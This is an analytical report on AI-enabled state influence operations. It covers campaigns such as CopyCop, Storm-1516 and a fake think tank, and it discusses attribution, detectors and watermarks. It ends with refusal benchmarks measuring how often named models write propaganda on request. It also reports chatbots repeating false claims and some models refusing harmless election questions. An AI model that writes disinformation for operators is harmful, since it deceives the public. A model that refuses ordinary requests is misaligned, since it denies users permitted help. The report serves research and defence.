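| Three | The message reaches new communities on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, before newspapers covered it |
| Four | Mainstream media report it | Reuters briefly reported a false story about Qatar's World Cup preparations from a fake website run by an Iranian operation |
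| Five | A celebrity or politician repeats it | The musician Roger Waters falsely called the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue group, fake |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence | Russian hackers obtained Democratic Party emails in 2016, and their release led senior officials to resign |

From Category Three upwards, an operation can normally climb only if outsiders pass on its message. Nimmo counts even hostile coverage if it introduces the message to a new audience. A call for violence is an exception because it is enough by itself to put an operation in Category Six.

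An operation can rank in a high category without reaching a large audience. In May 2016, the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged people to bring guns. Nimmo places this in Category Six, yet fewer than a dozen people came to the anti-Muslim rally and about 60 to the counter-protest. Nobody was hurt. An operation can also drop down the scale, as the agency's did after 2016.

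*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that the scale works for operations meant to go viral but misses those that don't need a large audience. It cites a service that Anthropic disrupted in 2025, which used fake personas to promote political views for paying clients. Anthropic concluded that investigators also needed ways to measure how well such personas build relationships and join communities. For example, an account that spent a year befriending the forty people who run a town's political forum would stay in Category One, though it might matter more to a local election than a false story that a national newspaper printed and withdrew.

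Investigators can also misjudge what counts as outside help. OpenAI once put a Russian operation in Category Three because it appeared to have partners, then reconsidered in *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) after finding that the partnerships were probably fictional.

### A think tank with borrowed experts

The International Burke Institute, the supposed think tank that OpenAI exposed in August 2026, used the names of real scholars to appear credible. Its website gave an address in Israel and listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. Fortune (2026) contacted one listed author, who had not known the site was using her name, and found that other listed experts had died before the institute existed. Jessica Brandt, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, reports that the list included at least three of the council's own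 current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being its partner. The institute insists it is a legitimate think tank.

OpenAI checked 36 articles on the site and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. An article on migration carried the name and photograph of Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry, perhaps because one of its real authors was called Kate Hooper. The site also published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia and disparaged Western countries.

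The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts that promoted the site's articles, along with replies to real users on Substack. OpenAI's models wrote none of the articles. Brandt credits AI with removing the language mistakes that used to expose such campaigns, but the operation's other material still had many. One article called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for traffic light. A Telegram channel posing as an American news outlet promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

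Most of the operation's posts got few views, although its Telegram channels generally had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three, meaning that it used several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real people.

The operators may have been building credibility for later. According to Brandt, Meta removed related accounts from Facebook and Instagram and found that the operators had also tried to place fabricated research papers on genuine academic sites. A journalist who found one of those papers might take the institute more seriously. So far, though, the famous names have not attracted their usual audiences.

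### Employees who did not know whom they worked for

"Dark Clark", the Russian operation in Latin America, did much better. OpenAI rated it Category Five, the first operation it had disrupted to receive that rating. The operation's front, the Social Research Center, claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre's local employees did their research in good faith. This gave the centre real research to publish, but forgeries attracted most of the traceable attention.

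Bot Mutiny describes a campaign that started in Peru. The operators say that in May 2026 they emailed schools, posing as Lima's regional education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose memory still divides Ukrainians and Poles. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and some included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. This fits Category Five, since Nimmo's definition of a celebrity includes politicians.

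CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) describes similar forgeries in Ecuador, including a fake recording of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. As with the recording about La Paz's water supply, the operators chose a subject that people were already likely to be angry about.

Besides writing internal reports with ChatGPT, the operators used it to create fake leaked documents and scripts for recordings, some of which circulated online, as Antoniuk notes. So AI wrote part of what spread, but a person could have written the email to the schools in an hour. The email spread because it appeared to come from a real authority and concerned an old dispute.

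The operators' reports are poor evidence of success, because the operators had a reason to exaggerate to their bosses and took credit for events they had nothing to do with. The press coverage and official denials are better evidence that the stories reached the public, but they don't show how many people believed them.

### Editors who accepted the articles

AI text mattered more in "Bogus Bylines", OpenAI's name for the Iranian campaign with seven invented journalists. The operators used ChatGPT to refine long English articles about the US-Iran conflict and to draft emails offering them to editors. According to Bot Mutiny, Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that AI helped the operators produce language that seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

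The campaign still depended on those outlets. OpenAI found almost 100 articles published between July 2025 and October 2026, or six to seven a month. CopyCop's websites could publish that many in half a day, but they had no established readership. One outlet that carried the Iranian articles had nearly two million Facebook followers. However, publication did not always mean that an editor had approved the article. One persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where staff do not review posts before publication.

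The same operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. OpenAI put the articles in Category Four and the comments in Category Two. The operators used ChatGPT for both, so the difference probably came from the outlets rather than the quality of the text. The comparison is imperfect because people read articles and comments for different reasons.

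OpenAI sees the same pattern across the 30 covert influence operations it has exposed. Campaigns that placed stories in established outlets appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the Chinese data-centre posts, which came from fake accounts, spread meaningfully beyond those accounts.

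This pattern is partly true by definition if we measure reach with the Breakout Scale, because mainstream press coverage puts an operation in Category Four. Counts of readers would be a better test. The Iranian articles often attracted few comments or reactions, so an outlet's two million followers are an upper limit on the attention an operator might get from them, and probably far above the attention they received.

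### Changing the subject instead of people's minds

Sceptics doubt that covert campaigns change many minds, while people who worry about AI swarms think future campaigns might. Linvill and his Clemson colleague Patrick Warren argue that a campaign can succeed without changing what anybody believes. They say researchers have concentrated on votes and individual behaviour, when an operator may only want to change what people talk about. Linvill told Jackson and Hendrix that this can be just as powerful as persuasion, because policymakers may take the conversation for public opinion.

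Warren, Linvill and their co-authors tested this in *Measuring the Impact of State-Sponsored Narrative Laundering* (*PNAS*, 2026) by studying Storm-1516, the campaign behind the false stories about Volodymyr Zelenskyy's luxuries. The campaign had become unusually prominent by then. In *400 and Counting* (2025), Maitland and Lee analysed a database of false claims about the war and found that Russia's influence operations had overtaken its official state media that year as the largest source.

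Narrative laundering means hiding where a story came from. It succeeds when people reached by Storm-1516's influencers repeat the story without knowing it came from Russia. Clemson University's *Clemson Media Forensics Hub digs into Russian 'narrative laundering'* follows a story that Ukraine's first lady spent $1 million on Cartier jewellery and got a shop employee fired. The story appeared on the website of *The Nation*, a Nigerian newspaper, and on other African news sites.

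The stories are simple enough to repeat easily. In Lawfare, researchers whose team identified Storm-1516 describe a short video of masked men in uniform, made to provoke supporters of Donald Trump. They believe Storm-1516 produced it.

For the *PNAS* study, the researchers tracked each story by a distinctive word, such as "yacht", and measured the share of posts on X about Zelenskyy that contained it. The share was practically zero for several weeks before each story appeared, and then it rose. This method needs only the number of posts, which is much easier to get from X than the posts themselves. The researchers also read a large sample of posts in full to check that the counts were not misleading. The 11 stories covered a year and a half, and their share averaged about 8 per cent, which Linvill said any marketing company would celebrate.

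The sudden rise from almost nothing is strong evidence that the stories caused these posts. But the average probably overstates the campaign's typical reach, because the researchers chose stories that were already well documented, and a story that nobody noticed is less likely to be. A story's share also depends on how many other posts there are about the same subject. If 8,000 out of 100,000 posts about Zelenskyy mention a yacht, the story's share is 8 per cent, but if a peace summit raises the total to 400,000, the same 8,000 posts make up only 2 per cent.

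Some of the people who posted about the yacht would presumably have criticised Zelenskyy for something else that week. The story would then have changed what they complained about without making them more hostile. That is still a success by Linvill and Warren's standard, but a much smaller one than turning supporters of Ukraine against its president.

The study also tracked Google searches for the stories. Searches are a useful sign of attention because someone usually has to be curious enough to type them, whereas a single operator can post from many accounts. But people also search for stories they doubt, so searches are a poor sign of belief.

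The remaining step in the argument is that public conversation affects political decisions, which counts of posts and searches cannot establish. Dark Clark offers a little support, since Bolivia's government took the false recording about La Paz seriously enough to deny it. A denial is much weaker evidence than a change of policy would be.

### When a chatbot repeats the story

People who search for a rumour now often see an AI-written answer before any links, as happened with the false video about James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S. Midterms*, the video appeared on 20 October 2026, and more than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, until X suspended the account that posted it. Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516.

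By the next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation when asked about it. AI Overview cited sources that did not mention the matter. Developers don't retrain large models overnight, so these tools had almost certainly picked up the claim from the live web. Brandt, who wrote the article, attributes the problem to a data void. Journalists had not yet had time to publish a reliable account, and the false one was easy to find.

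The Talarico case doesn't establish Brandt's claim that chatbots can help such a story reach a far broader audience than a social media post could. The monitoring company NewsGuard found the false answers by asking the tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Most voters who asked the same thing had probably already heard the rumour, so the tools may have done more to confirm it than to spread it. That could still be harmful, especially if people ask a chatbot whether a suspicious video is genuine.

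The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, whose sites published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, may be trying to influence chatbots. Researchers disagree about whether it has changed chatbots' answers. In early 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false stories that the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the stories about a third of the time. That October, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reported in the *Misinformation Review* that only 5 per cent of the chatbot answers they collected repeated Kremlin disinformation. They thought that gaps in reliable information explained these answers better than successful manipulation did.

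GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) gives more support to the explanation based on gaps. GDI, which studies disinformation, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. It assessed 128 answers from the two models, and each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven out of ten of its answers.

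These percentages measure different things. GDI looked for data voids, so its figure describes how models perform under bad conditions, and it includes claims that are disputed but not necessarily false. NewsGuard chose stories it already knew the network was spreading and worded some of its questions to invite a false answer. None of the three studies shows how often an ordinary user would come across the network's claims.

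If gaps are the main cause, the total of 3.6 million articles is a poor measure of the danger. A dozen articles might shape an answer about an obscure dispute in a small town, while thousands might not affect one about a major battle that every newspaper has covered.

### From an audience to an effect

Reach has to be combined with persuasion to estimate how much a campaign changes opinion. The simplest way is to multiply three numbers:

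total effect = people reached × share who engage × effect per person

Suppose an operator had an audience as large as the Talarico video's and a chatbot ready to talk to everyone in it. For the effect per person, take 13 points on a scale from 0 to 100. This lies between the 11.9 points by which the standard GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories and the 13.6 points for the jailbroken version. Nobody has measured how many people who see a covert account's post would go on to have a long conversation with it, so assume that 1 per cent would:

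850,000 × 0.01 × 13 = 110,500

The unit here is one person moving by one point. The average effect across everyone who saw the video is 0.13 points, a hundredth of the effect in the laboratory. The chatbot is as persuasive as it was in the laboratory, but the average is lower because 99 per cent of the audience never talks to it.

The table applies the same 13 points to other audiences. The obscure post is given 57 views, the number received by the least viewed of the six Russian-linked posts on X. The shares are invented, except for the laboratory's, which is 100% because everyone whose opinion was measured took part in a conversation.

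| Setting | People reached | Share who engage | Total effect | Average effect per person reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment | 1,000 | 100% | 13,000 | 13 points |
| Viral video | 850,000 | 1% | 110,500 | 0.13 points |
| Viral video that interests fewer people | 850,000 | 0.1% | 11,050 | 0.013 points |
| Obscure post | 57 | 1% | About 7 | 0.13 points |
| Local forum | 5,000 | 20% | 13,000 | 2.6 points |

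The local forum is the most worrying case. It has a larger total effect than a viral video with an engagement rate of 0.1 per cent, although its audience is 170 times smaller. An average shift of 2.6 points could matter in a close vote on a new road or a school closure, but such a campaign would get a low rating on the Breakout Scale.

Thirteen points is probably too high an estimate for any of these settings outside the laboratory, because the experiments left out people with firm opinions and some of the effect would fade within weeks. People may also change their beliefs without changing what they do. Someone who moves from 30 to 43 on the scale still thinks the claim is more likely false than true.

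The formula also leaves out the kind of success that Linvill and Warren describe. The fake email to schools in Lima may not have changed anyone's opinion of Ukraine, in which case its total effect by the formula would be zero, but newspapers on two continents reported the story.

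## Can the operator be identified?

Investigators can often show that a set of accounts is coordinated and can sometimes identify who runs it, but they seldom prove who pays for the operation. Knowing whether a machine wrote the posts helps little with any of this.

A campaign in Argentina shows that some of these findings can be made without the others. It defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest there, on Facebook pages that posed as local news outlets. OpenAI knew that many of the comments were machine-written because its own models had produced them. The accounts clearly worked together, since one user had pasted in instructions for each fake account to post 20 times a day. Facebook shows where a page's managers are, and several of these pages listed Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. OpenAI connected the Pakistani part of the work to an operator for hire, which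 suggests that someone was paying, but it did not name a client.

| Finding | Evidence that supports it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A machine wrote this text | The developer's own record of producing it, or instructions to the model left in the text | Whether the person posting it was deceiving anyone |
| These accounts act together | Identical wording, posts minutes apart, accounts created in batches, shared servers and certificates | Whether they are fake, since real supporters of a cause also coordinate |
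| This group runs them | Login records, working hours and language, server locations, internal documents | Whether the group has a client |
| This sponsor pays | Contracts, bank records, leaked documents, government investigations | How much the sponsor decides |

Evidence of where a network operates can easily be mistaken for evidence of who runs it. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) recalls her work at the Stanford Internet Observatory, where she analysed networks that Twitter had removed. Twitter's data on internet addresses, login patterns and devices might make the company confident that a network operated from China, but did not always establish who ran it or whether the Chinese government was involved.

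Funding is especially hard for outsiders to see. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large Telegram following, asked ChatGPT to edit plans for election interference in Africa. The most ambitious project had a proposed budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no matching activity on the ground. A proposed budget shows what somebody hoped to earn, and the client may never have agreed to it.

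### How investigators tied CopyCop to Russia

The case against CopyCop took more than a year to build. Researchers at Clemson University first connected DCWeekly, the older site in the network, with new sites that imitated defunct American newspapers. Recorded Future then looked for other sites with the same owner.

Recorded Future's best clue came from the software that counted visitors to CopyCop's sites. The sites reported their traffic to a single server running Matomo, a free analytics program that gives each website a number. The server accepted only numbers from one to twelve, so Recorded Future could tell that it was tracking twelve sites and then match each number to a site, starting with DCWeekly as number one.

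Some of the sites also shared security certificates, the files that let a browser check a website's identity and encrypt the connection. DCWeekly shared one with another news site and the analytics server, and three of the invented American newspapers shared another. Unrelated websites can use the same hosting company, so one overlap of this kind would prove little. But the certificates, analytics, page designs and invented journalists all overlapped, and Recorded Future concluded that the sites almost certainly had the same operators.

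Recorded Future tried to locate those operators by looking behind Cloudflare, an American service that stands between most of the sites and their visitors. It traced one site's underlying server to the network of a Moscow telephone company. The domain name of a fake BBC site had once pointed to the same server. That site attacked a BBC journalist who had written about John Mark Dougan, the American in Moscow behind DCWeekly, and few people besides Dougan would have had a motive to do so. Dougan had already said in March 2024 that he owned the new sites, although he denied that they were part of a Russian influence operation.

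It was harder to establish whether the Russian state was involved. Recorded Future noted that known Russian networks and the Russian embassy in South Africa shared CopyCop's stories. CopyCop in turn promoted material from InfoRos, a supposed news agency that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, very likely runs. These links suggest state involvement but don't prove it, because anyone can repeat a useful story without working for the person who wrote it. In May 2024, Recorded Future thought CopyCop was "very likely" operated from Russia and aligned with the government, but saw only a "realistic possibility" that the government gave it strategy, support or oversight.

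The *New York Times* had earlier linked the new sites to remnants of the Internet Research Agency. Recorded Future found no evidence for this beyond CopyCop's promotion of a foundation that the agency's late owner, Yevgeny Prigozhin, had financed. So investigators who agreed about the websites could still disagree about who was behind them.

By September 2025, Recorded Future considered it very likely that Dougan ran the sites with support from the GRU and the Center for Geopolitical Expertise in Moscow. The *Washington Post* and the US Treasury had already reported links among all three, including reports that the GRU helped pay for Dougan's servers. Certificates and visitor counters had shown which sites belonged together, but the evidence about money came from the *Post* and the Treasury.

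None of this depended on detecting AI-written text. The articles with leftover instructions proved that CopyCop used a language model, but Recorded Future did not cite them as evidence of Russian involvement. Image files were more helpful in tracing the articles' source. Some had Cyrillic characters in their names, which led to headlines on the Russian news site Gazeta.ru.

Investigators found the later sites by similar means. The 35 sites aimed at Americans in 2025 were all registered on 29 January and almost certainly shared a server. Recorded Future followed that server to Truefact, the supposed fact-checking organisation. One of Truefact's sites shared a Russian internet address with Dougan's personal projects. Timing and wording helped investigators with the influencers, two of whom promoted the same false story about Moldova within 20 minutes of each other, using an identical script.

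### Paperwork that exposed an operation

Using a chatbot can also expose an operator. The ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement wanted help with status reports, and OpenAI's investigators used those reports as a guide to what to look for elsewhere.

One report mentioned a Japanese hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", which the team launched against Sanae Takaichi. The phrase was odd enough that few people would have used it by chance. OpenAI found it on X, the blogging service Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, often on accounts created in late October 2025, when the campaign was supposed to have started. In November, a more natural Japanese version of the hashtag appeared with the same cartoons. One YouTube channel used both versions on copies of the same video, which suggests that the same people had corrected their Japanese.

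Other details connected the user to much older operations. The reports described a website that published dissidents' personal information under the name "pro-Japan exhibition hall". OpenAI had already found a site with that name in its logo and, in 2024, linked it to a Chinese network called Spamouflage. Meta attributed that network to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user also described faking the death of a dissident, Jie Lijian. Voice of America had reported in 2023 on false obituaries and photographs of Jie's gravestone.

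The posts that OpenAI found did not appear to come from its own models, so a perfect detector of ChatGPT's writing would have missed them. OpenAI identified the campaign because somebody had used ChatGPT for the office work.

The user may still have exaggerated, since the reports were presumably meant to impress a superior. OpenAI could not verify what happened offline, including a claim that operators had posed as American immigration officials to intimidate a dissident. But some of the figures were probably not invented, because they show so little success. In one update, the user's unit claimed over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of those posts (less than 0.3 per cent) had received over 300 shares or comments.

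### What investigators lose when the model is private

An operator who runs a model on private machines leaves no such record with a developer. Had the operators in these cases done so, OpenAI would not have seen the instructions in the Rudnev case, the manager's edits to the Godsin articles or the reports about Takaichi. These documents are valuable because they can show who gives orders, which public posts rarely do.

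Much of the other evidence is unaffected. Platforms still see how accounts log in, websites still need servers, and employees still get paid. Recorded Future became more confident about CopyCop's sponsor after the network had very likely moved to private models, because its case had never relied on a developer's records. Running a model can also leave traces. In March 2025, a web address connected to Dougan displayed the login page of a program for chatting with models on one's own servers.

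The loss is greater for an operation that exists only as social media accounts, because it has no websites for outsiders to examine and the platform may hold nearly all the technical evidence. The campaigns that the *New York Times* described in September 2026 mostly ran on Chinese open-weight models, and the public knows about them largely through American officials who spoke anonymously. Those officials may well be right, but nobody outside government can retrace their reasoning the way other researchers could with CopyCop's certificates.

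### Why detectors and watermarks help so little

Software that recognises machine-written text addresses only the first of the four findings. Most of the articles that OpenAI checked on the International Burke Institute's website were copied from real authors, so a good detector would correctly have classified them as human-written. Dark Clark's local employees did real research. A detector could also flag the many honest people who ask a chatbot to tidy up their posts.

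Readers cannot do the job themselves. In the 2025 study by Williams and colleagues, British participants thought that people had written most of the items produced by Llama 3 and Gemini. Software can do better, but even a small error rate causes trouble on a large platform. Suppose that 1,000 of a million accounts belong to covert operations. A detector catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the genuine accounts:

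900 / (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8 per cent

Eleven out of every twelve flagged accounts would belong to innocent people. These numbers are invented, and they overstate the detector's accuracy because they are based on the assumption that no genuine user posts machine-written text.

Detectors are more useful alongside other evidence. If investigators also require suspicious timing, and that test has the same error rates and makes unrelated mistakes, 810 covert accounts and about 100 genuine ones remain:

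810 / (810 + 100) ≈ 89 per cent

Grimme tested roughly this approach on planted campaigns in 2026. But the two kinds of mistake are often related. For example, supporters of a real protest might draft their posts with the same chatbot and publish them on the same evening, and both tests would wrongly flag them.

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a model puts into its text. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Ordinary writing draws about half of its words from the favoured group, while watermarked writing draws more. A detector with the key counts the favoured words, k, out of n words in total and calculates how unusual the result is:

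z = (k − n/2) / (√n / 2)

If 60 per cent of the words in watermarked text come from the favoured half, an 800-word article would score about 5.7. Ordinary writing would score that high by chance less than once in ten million articles. A 40-word comment would score only about 1.3, and roughly one human comment in eight would score as high. An investigator could pool twenty comments to get 800 words, but would first need to know that they came from the same source, which is harder.

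A developer also cannot count on a watermark in text from an open-weight model, because people who run the model on their own machines control how it produces text. With a hosted model, the developer may have the original text, which is better evidence than a watermark. One article from the Godsin account appeared on a Ghanaian website with its dashes missing, apparently to disguise its origin. OpenAI had the original, so it could still match the two.

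### Fewer people who can check

Platforms used to give outside researchers much more evidence. Between 2019 and 2024, the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of influence operations and of networks that platforms had removed. Twitter often supplied the posts, and researchers then examined what the accounts had done, whether they were active elsewhere, and whether the company's explanation was convincing. According to DiResta, the additional evidence sometimes, but not always, supported the platform's explanation.

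On 26 October 2022, Twitter released data on six networks aimed at the American midterm elections, three linked to China and three to Iran. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84 per cent) had no likes. Without the data, the public would have known that supporters of foreign governments were posting about the election, but not that hardly anyone responded. Elon Musk bought Twitter the day after the release, and DiResta describes a company announcement in August 2026 as its first public takedown in years.

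In the interview that Jackson and Hendrix published, Patrick Warren said that some monitoring tools count posts without providing much of their text, and his team relied mainly on such counts to study Storm-1516. These counts work well for studying a known story with a distinctive keyword, but they are much less useful for discovering which accounts act together, because that requires knowing what each account said and when.

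The American government has also withdrawn from much of this work. It closed the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda. Sarah Rogers, an under secretary at the department, has accused the centre of "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election, through a research partnership that DiResta helped to run. DiResta replies that the centre sent the partnership 15 relevant tips, that researchers thought nine were worth passing to platforms, and that none included a request to remove anything. She is defending her own work, but she links to the full documents, so readers can check her account.

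Governments are best placed to find out who pays for a campaign, because they can obtain bank records and intelligence that researchers cannot. The Treasury's findings on CopyCop are an example. Officials were able to describe the AI-run campaigns to the *New York Times* in detail, so some of that capacity clearly remains. But anonymous briefings are a poor substitute for published evidence, particularly when the accusation is politically useful.

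### Who opposes American data centres?

In the dispute over data centres, people treated a limited finding as a much larger one. Investors and officials were already blaming China for local opposition when OpenAI reported on the data-centre posts in June 2026. OpenAI had fairly strong evidence that the users were in China. They wrote to ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese while posing as Americans, and they uploaded work reports about running social media accounts.

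There was less evidence about the separate group that criticised American tariffs. One user called its accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated commenters, and the group asked about protests and crowd movements in Shanghai. That vocabulary is typical of people associated with China's public security system, but it does not show who employed the group.

OpenAI also connected this group with X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data. None of those accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, but they reposted the group's material, and accounts from both sets quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it were new and had few or no followers. This is reasonable evidence of coordination, and again it doesn't depend on how the text was written.

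Critics mostly accept that the accounts were Chinese but dispute what others have concluded from them. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, argues that the reports describe small organisations with ineffective bots, whose behaviour makes it seem unlikely that the Communist Party directed them. OpenAI thought the data-centre team had provincial government clients, so the Chinese state may well have been involved at some level. But a contract with a province would not show that Beijing had ordered a campaign about American electricity bills. The Chinese embassy said it was unfamiliar with the research and opposed "groundless attacks or smears", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese propagandists stoking dissent over Trump tariffs, data centres* (2026).

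OpenAI has a stake in the subject. It needs data centres, one of the networks had attacked it directly, and it published the report under "Global Affairs", with much language about "democratic AI". Outsiders also cannot read the conversations its conclusions are based on. But its central finding, which put the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, did not help the investors' case. Ben Nimmo told reporters, "This was not a case of an influence operation creating a debate." OpenAI's stake may have affected which cases it published and how it presented them, but it doesn't seem to have inflated the results.

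Then, in August, X announced that it had found about 200,000 accounts in a suspected Chinese bot farm, of which 200 had posted about AI and energy. Walker (2026) reported the announcement under the headline *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, which claimed far more than 200 accounts could establish. Darren Linvill of Clemson University looked for the posts by searching an archive of suspended accounts for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement (Stan, 2026, *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*), while X's announcement had 3.2 million views.

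OpenAI had listed the same hashtag in June, and both X and OpenAI described posts about electricity auctions, illustrated with AI-generated cartoons. They had probably found the same small campaign. That makes the attribution somewhat stronger, because the companies hold different records, but treating the announcements as two campaigns would probably count the same one twice.

Opposition to data centres hardly needs a foreign explanation. A Gallup poll found that 71 per cent of Americans opposed building one in their community. Experts quoted in WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* thought any foreign interference was probably adding to existing tensions. Linvill found that Chinese state media were more interested in promoting China's own data centres. He couldn't rule out secret payments to American influencers, but saw no need for them.

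Foreign accounts do not necessarily work for a foreign government. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) found a page called "Kansas Life" that warned about data centres and was run from Bangladesh. Its managers could have had a political client, or could just have noticed that angry posts about data centres attract visitors.

A mistaken attribution harmed people in Utah. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and investor in a huge data centre planned there, called two local organisations Chinese "cells", said his team had examined internet addresses, and claimed that millions of dollars had come from the Chinese Communist Party. According to WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, both organisations denied it, and tax documents showed that one of them, Alliance for a Better Utah, had revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, similar to previous years.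 O'Leary did not respond to requests for comment. An internet address could not have shown who was paying these groups anyway. Meanwhile, the chairman of a congressional committee had asked the FBI's director and two presidential advisers for a briefing on Chinese influence in the debate.

### Would proof of personhood help?

The anonymous proof-of-personhood credential that Schroeder and colleagues favour would avoid some of these problems by limiting how many accounts one person can run. A platform would not have to decide whether a post was machine-written or whom its author worked for.

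Such a rule could shrink some operations considerably. The Chinese user's reports mentioned 300 operators in one province, while the wider effort used thousands of accounts. If each operator were limited to one account per platform, the province could run at most 300 on each. A bot farm with 200,000 accounts would need 200,000 people. But the accounts that Linvill examined had no audience, so the rule would work best against operations that already achieve little. It would not have stopped Storm-1516's influencers or Dark Clark's employees, who were real people.

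If governments issued the credentials, one that runs covert operations could certify people who don't exist. Other countries would have to decide whether to trust its credentials, and rejecting them would also shut out that government's critics.

Those critics would suffer most from being identified. The Chinese user described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman suspected of posting one pro-Taiwan tweet. Even if a credential hid her name, she would have had to trust that it did, and a leak could harm her far more than it would harm a paid commentator. Making the credential optional would only partly solve this, because dissidents would have good reasons not to apply and readers might start to ignore accounts without one.

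Stricter enforcement against suspected fakes can hurt the same people. The user claimed that operators had provoked the Chinese dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X, filed thousands of complaints about his replies, and created dozens of accounts that imitated his. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but in November 2025 it found that X had restricted Hui's account and that a search for his name brought up several impostors. A credential might have reduced the number of impostors and would have made false complaints harder to file in bulk. It would not have helped the two organisations in Utah, which were already posting under their own names.

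## What do tests of refusal show?

Refusal tests show which models will write propaganda when asked, and models vary greatly. The tests show much less about whether a refusal would hinder an operator, because an operator needs only one model that complies.

### How a refusal test works

Researchers write a set of requests, send them to a model, have a judge label the answers, and calculate the compliance rate, which is the share of answers that provided what was requested. The judge is usually another language model because there are often thousands of answers, and the researchers check a sample of its labels by hand.

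Williams and colleagues built an early test of this kind, called DisElect, for the 2025 study in *PLoS ONE* that also compared the costs of human and machine-written articles. They produced the requests by filling in templates. For false claims about how to vote in Britain, they combined four claims with 50 towns and two political outlooks, and asked for four kinds of content:

200 news articles + 100 account profiles + 400 posts + 400 replies = 1,100 requests

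Another 1,100 requests covered claims about 50 members of Parliament. The judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, sorted the answers into open refusals, soft refusals (such as a neutral post in place of an angry one), incoherent answers and compliance. The oldest models often produced nothing usable, and without the incoherent category those failures could be mistaken for refusals.

Only three of the 13 models, Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro, openly refused more than a tenth of the requests in any part of the test, although the researchers made no attempt to get around safeguards. Their refusals depended on much more than how harmful the request was. All three refused more often when the request called for a right-wing voice than a left-wing one, and when the politician was a woman or belonged to the Labour Party. Llama 2 and Gemma also refused some harmless questions about elections.

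### Fresh claims every week

A fixed list of requests goes out of date, and developers can train their models to pass it. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) instead uses claims that change every week. Its software collects about a million articles and posts a week from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states, and extracts their claims. A language model then scores each new claim from 1 to 10 for the harm it would do if it were false and many people believed it. A second model checks the claim against mainstream news and fact-checking sites. The test uses only claims with high harm scores, and its results exclude any that the second model found to be true.

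Each week, the researchers put 50 claims to 17 models using four types of request, which makes 200 requests per model. The simplest type asks only for a social media post, and the most elaborate gives the model a role, such as an advocacy campaigner. No request mentions where the claim came from or whether it is true. The models complied most often with the simplest type, so an operator would not have needed a clever cover story.

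The judge, a small model from the French company Mistral, classifies how each post treats the claim. Suppose the claim is that a foreign laboratory caused a disease outbreak. A post that repeats this preserves the claim, and one that adds an invented death toll amplifies it. A post that says only that some residents have questions about the laboratory attenuates it, meaning that most or all of the harmful part is gone. Preserved and amplified claims count as compliance. The judge's labels matched those of human reviewers 92.3 per cent of the time on whether a model had complied, but only 84.6 per cent of the time on the exact category, so the breakdown by category is less reliable than the overall compliance rate.

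The table gives results for eight of the 17 models, as percentages of their answers.

| Model (developer) | Compliance | Amplified | Preserved | Attenuated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 9.0 | 1.1 | 7.9 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 13.2 | 0.5 | 12.8 | 20.0 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 25.3 | 0.7 | 24.5 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44.5 | 0.0 | 44.5 | 35.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 61.7 | 17.3 | 44.4 | 2.1 |
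| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 63.8 | 1.5 | 62.3 | 11.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 78.3 | 9.5 | 68.8 | 6.3 |
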